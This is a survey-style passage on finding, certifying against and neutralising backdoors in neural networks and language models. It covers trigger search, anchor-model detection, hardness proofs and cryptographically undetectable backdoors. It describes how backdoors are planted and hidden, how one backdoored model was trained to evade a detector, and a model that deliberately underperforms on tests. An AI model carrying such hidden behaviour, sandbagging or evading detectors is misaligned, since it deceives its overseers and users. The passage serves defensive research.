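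Some backdoors respond to a meaning instead of a specific phrase. A model might behave differently when a prompt mentions fruit, or when the text suggests the year is 2028. Many different phrases can activate such a backdoor, so a defender who recovers one of them may not learn what they have in common.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) already knew the backdoor's output and searched for the concept underlying its trigger. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue. Each feature has an automatically generated label, such as "astrological signs".

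Their simplest method gives the model ordinary prompts and computes the gradient of the loss for the known output. It then ranks the features by how much adding each one should make that output more likely. A second method adds several features to the activations and adjusts their strengths v to minimise

loss for the known output + λ × sum of the absolute values of v

The second term favours solutions that use only a few features, which are easier to interpret. The search is continuous and runs over concepts, so the result does not need to be converted back to tokens.

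Qin and colleagues tested these methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a backdoor that produced a fixed response to certain subjects. The first refused prompts about fruit. The second gave its fixed response only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third only when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of those without it.

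The researchers identified all three triggers. For the fruit and snow sports trigger, the gradient method first found only snow. When they switched to prompts about snow, it also found fruit. The second method found both at once. One researcher designed the astrology backdoor, and another identified its trigger knowing only the response. He still had to test combinations of the suggested features because the list also included unrelated ones, such as medical conditions.

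The fixed responses helped somewhat because they mentioned fruit, snow or pseudoscience, though the fruit trigger could still be recovered from just "I won't answer". The methods failed in more realistic tests. In one, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found activation changes that made the model warn about bananas, but no feature related to peanuts. In another, they tried to recover the concept of Mars in an ordinary model from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The gradient method found a feature related to Mars in only one of three layers, and the second method found none among its ten strongest features.

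These experiments do not give a false positive rate because the methods start from a known backdoor output and do not test whether a model has a backdoor. The methods also require the model's weights and a suitable sparse autoencoder. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on this approach, though they think better methods could succeed.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the target output. The defender trains a clean model, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those where their activations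 still differ.

One of the backdoors made Qwen2.5-7B quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups of test prompts, although its prompts did not express the obsession needed to activate the backdoor. The method's main advantage is that a defender does not have to guess the exact trigger if prompts on a related subject also stand out.

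Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models and four with other hidden behaviours. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. Rankings for the backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with averages of 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. The method also worked well on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions. It was much weaker on political censorship. For a DeepSeek model, the score was 0.22, barely above the random average of 0.16, and no relevant group was in the top ten.

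Some of the better results may be too optimistic. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and a real defender might not think to include those groups. The triggers of two backdoored models were arbitrary strings, and these models' high scores came from groups of harmful requests. Two clean models trained to refuse such requests in different ways might also differ on those prompts.

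The result is only a ranking, so some group will come first even in a clean model, and a threshold at the top 5% would still mark about 26 of the 518 groups. The defender has to examine the leading groups and decide whether they indicate a hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report how often this process would lead someone to suspect a clean model.

The researchers also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's, as an attacker might do to avoid detection. In the mildest versions of this training, the relevant group fell from first place to ninth or thirty-first, depending on the training prompts. But the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of the prompts meant to activate it. They tried this on only one backdoor, so it is unclear whether other attackers would face the same trade-off.

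Testing nearby prompts is little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to these triggers, provided that the model has memorised them. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation, but their method could strengthen those signs.

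## What a failed search proves

A search that finds no trigger shows only that the inputs it tried have unremarkable margins. Each of those margins is a lower bound on the class's maximum margin, and no number of lower bounds can rule out a higher margin on an untried input. To prove that no trigger exists, a defender needs an upper bound that covers every permitted input, which annealing's convergence theorem does not supply.

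A failed search can be evidence that a model is clean, but the strength of that evidence depends on which backdoors the search can find. Discrete CSO, the penalised token search by Li and colleagues, detected 305 of 320 planted backdoors and passed 75 of 80 clean models. Suppose one in ten of a supplier's models has a backdoor of the same kind. Only about 0.6% of the models that pass the test would then have one. But the same search missed the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in all ten models that contained it. If the supplier's backdoors were all like that, about 10.6% of the models that pass would have one, slightly more than the 10% before the test, because the search also rejects a few clean models.

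Repeating a failed search helps only if it failed by chance. A new random start may lead to a different local maximum, but accretion on the same reviews gives the same result every time.

### Why no fast method can always succeed

Finding the largest output of a neural network over binary inputs is NP-hard. A fast method that always succeeded would solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that can be rewritten as a small network.

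A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". Each clause contains three literals, each of which is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

To build the network, represent each variable by a bit, with 1 for true. A literal then has the value x or 1 − x. If t is the number of true literals in a clause, the clause contributes

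1 − max(0, 1 − t)

A three-literal clause contributes 1 − max(0, 1 − t), where t is the number of its literals that are true. The contribution is 0 if t is 0, and 1 if t is 1, 2 or 3. For "x1 or not x2 or x3", t is x1 + (1 − x2) + x3, so the contribution is 1 − max(0, x2 − x1 − x3). It is 0 only when x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, the one assignment that makes the clause false.

The whole network outputs the number of true clauses. With m clauses, its maximum output is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 otherwise, so computing the maximum would show whether the formula is satisfiable. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same gap in a proof for inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1. The network above needs only one hidden layer, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves a similar result for networks of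 that depth with a single output.

Settling for an approximate maximum does not help. Suppose the count of true clauses passes through one more unit:

max(0, count − (m − 1))

The output is now 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. The extra unit has the same form as the trigger term in the five-bit example. Even a method guaranteed only to come within a factor of a million of the maximum would have to determine whether the maximum is 1 or 0. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximation within any factor is also NP-hard for continuous inputs.

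The search can be hard even when the network has few inputs. The proof in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes all the variables in the base-4 digits of a single input number, with 1 for true and 3 for false.

However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast method that works on every network, but a particular trained network may be easy to search. It also describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it has little bearing on triggers of a fixed length, where the difficulty is the number of candidates.

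### Searching without any partial signal

If no part of a three-token trigger has any effect by itself, each failed test rules out only the candidate tested. With a 58,000-token vocabulary there are about 195 trillion candidates, and evaluating each one once would take about 620 years at 10,000 evaluations a second. Testing each on 50 reviews would take about 31,000 years.

In a year, one machine evaluating each candidate once would cover 0.16% of the possible three-token triggers. If it found nothing, a defender who initially put the probability of such a trigger at 10% should lower it only to 9.99%. With 10,000 machines, the full search would take about 23 days, but adding a fourth token would multiply the work by 58,000.

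Single-token triggers can be searched exhaustively, because testing every token on 50 reviews takes less than five minutes at the same speed. The first step of accretion does this, so even a failed run proves that no single token in the searched vocabulary scores better on those reviews than the best one found. A token outside that vocabulary, for example in a script that the defender left out, could still be a trigger.

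### Why trained backdoors are often easier to find

The 620-year figure holds only if nothing but the exact trigger works, but trained models often respond to other strings too. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments on partial triggers, the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor in gemma-3-270m. Some other models responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger.

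This tolerance greatly shortens the search. At 10,000 evaluations a second, trying every five-token string would take about two trillion years. If any three of the trigger's five tokens worked in any order, 60 three-token strings would set off the backdoor, and a search in random order would find one after about ten years on average. If one token were enough, trying the whole vocabulary would take under six seconds.

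In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how much an image trigger can change before it stops working. They looked for the smallest change within the trigger area that altered the network's prediction, then averaged its size over many images. Across ten types of attack on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse more easily detected backdoors that tolerated larger changes (r² = 0.60). A plausible reason is that a gradient search with large steps is less likely to jump over a wide target. But ten attacks and one detector are limited evidence, and the attacks also differ in other ways.

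Even a trigger that requires all its parts may leave a signal. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained language models to give a fixed response only when a prompt contained all of k chosen strings. He gave PICCOLO the fixed response but not the strings, and used it to propose prompts that might set off the backdoor. He then checked these prompts on the model and trained a second model to recognise the trigger rule from the results.

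For one or two strings, this took no more examples than training with perfect labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The fixed response probably starts to become more likely before the model outputs it, which would give PICCOLO the partial signal that the five-bit example lacks.

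An attacker can deliberately reduce a backdoor's tolerance, so a defender cannot count on it.

### Certifying an upper bound

Exact methods approach the maximum from above. They replace part of the network with something simpler that never scores lower, then maximise the resulting function exactly.

In the original five-bit example, let s be the number of trigger bits that are on. The term max(0, s − 2) is 0 at s = 0 and 1 at s = 3. The straight line s/3 joins these two points and never lies below the term between them. Therefore

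margin = x1 + x2 − s + 6·max(0, s − 2) ≤ x1 + x2 − s + 6·(s/3) = x1 + x2 + s ≤ 5

No input can have a margin above 5. Since 11111 reaches 5, it must be the best input, and proving this did not require checking the other 31.

Usually the first bound is too high. In the variant where at most three bits may be on and each natural bit adds 2, the same line gives a bound of 2·(x1 + x2) + s, which can be as large as 5. The best permitted input, 11000, has a margin of only 4. A method called branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem where the trigger term bends:

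- If s is at most 2, the trigger term is zero and the margin is 2·(x1 + x2) − s, which is at most 4.
- If s is at least 2, the margin is 2·(x1 + x2) + 5s − 12. At most 3 − s natural bits can be on, so this is at most 3s − 6, which is at most 3.

Together, the two cases prove that no permitted input gives a value above 4. A search that has already found 11000 can discard the second case immediately, because no input in that case gives a higher value.

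This certificate puts an upper limit on the margin but does not rule out a trigger. The example contains one, 00111, with a margin of 3. To exclude a backdoor, the certified limit would have to be lower than the smallest margin a working trigger could have.

The defender can give the same task to a general-purpose solver by writing it as a mixed-integer program. Linear inequalities describe the network, and a 0/1 variable for each ReLU unit, max(0, ·), records whether the unit is on. Input bits and one-hot tokens add more 0/1 variables. The solver first lets these variables take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an upper bound on the maximum. It then branches on variables that are neither 0 nor 1.

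*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that an algorithm can, in principle, give an exact answer to any question about a ReLU network that can be stated in a broad logical language. Finding that answer may take too long, because each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Good bounds may eliminate most of these, but they aren't guaranteed to.

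Another exact method divides the inputs into regions on which the network is linear and finds the maximum in each. A network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs can have about 79 million regions for five continuous inputs and 19 trillion for ten. Froese and colleagues show that enumerating these regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

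The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can be verified. If the permitted inputs lie close to a single image, most units may stay on or stay off throughout that region, which leaves few cases to check even in a fairly large network. A certificate against triggers has to cover every permitted trigger at once, so many more units may remain undecided, even in a much smaller network. In language models, attention also multiplies activations together, which the linear inequalities for ReLUs cannot describe exactly. None of the text searches described so far produced an upper bound on the margin.

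Relaxing tokens into continuous vectors does not by itself give an upper bound on the scores of all possible texts. Gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum of the relaxed problem, and a text the search never found could score higher than that maximum.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography gives reason to expect that some backdoors will evade every practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can switch the label of any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

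They prove two main theorems, which give the detector different access:

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector sees | Outputs for inputs of its choice | All weights and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard in the worst case |
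| Classifiers covered | Those from any training procedure | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features |

A related white-box result covers random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

No efficient algorithm without the key can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier in the black-box theorem differs from the original, even with access to the weights. Someone who examines the weights might notice that the model has changed and still be unable to find a trigger.

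These theorems apply to an attacker who controls the training procedure. A poisoner may control only some of the data, so the theorems do not imply that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably not meet their white-box standard for undetectability, because earlier defences can find statistical traces of it. The white-box theorem also does not cover large language models.

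Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of the lattice-based result. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own theorem covers some deep networks with discrete inputs, but it requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much.

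In these networks, the weights of models with and without the backdoor have almost the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing time has little chance of telling them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find different inputs with unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. This backdoor differs from a trigger phrase, which forces a target class.

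Kaneko proves that if a poisoning attacker can teach a model a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and learn the rule about as well. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from these examples.

Kaneko's experiments are consistent with this. With 10,000 trigger examples, models learned a rule based on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, and attackers and defenders both reached about 85% to 94% accuracy. For a rule that depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, both stayed near 50%, no better than guessing.

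However, the theorem assumes that the defender already has thousands of labelled trigger examples. Trigger inversion is meant to produce such examples, and someone searching a suspect model usually starts with none. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself provide them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's outputs over many copies of each input, each with a little noise added. This blocks backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes. Fine-tuning offers no guarantee either, because they prove that any network has an equivalent version that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

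*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead shows how to correct errors without knowing which inputs cause them, using a faulty calculator as an example. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels u. The chance that any of the three calls fails is at most about 45%, so a majority vote over many random choices of u almost always gives the right sum.

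They prove that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in models, using only the models' outputs. The proofs rely on assumptions about the correct labels, not about the suspect model. For example, one method works if the correct labels are close to a linear function of the input, and another if they are close to a polynomial. The methods could in principle neutralise even a cryptographically undetectable backdoor. But nobody has shown that the sentiment of a film review is close to either kind of function, so the guarantee does not extend to the text classifiers in the earlier experiments.

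A defender can also wait for the trigger and recognise it when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker chooses a function and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

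One defence is to check an input by predicting its label from a small random sample of other inputs, labelled by the suspect function. A small sample will rarely include an input whose label the attacker has changed. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's label for the input. With unlimited computing time, this works if the share of inputs with changed labels is small enough relative to the complexity of the functions involved.

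An efficient defence exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker could hide the alteration inside an obfuscated program. The guarantees also require the trigger to be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues show that defence can be impossible if the attacker chooses it, as the attackers did with "Tell me seriously".
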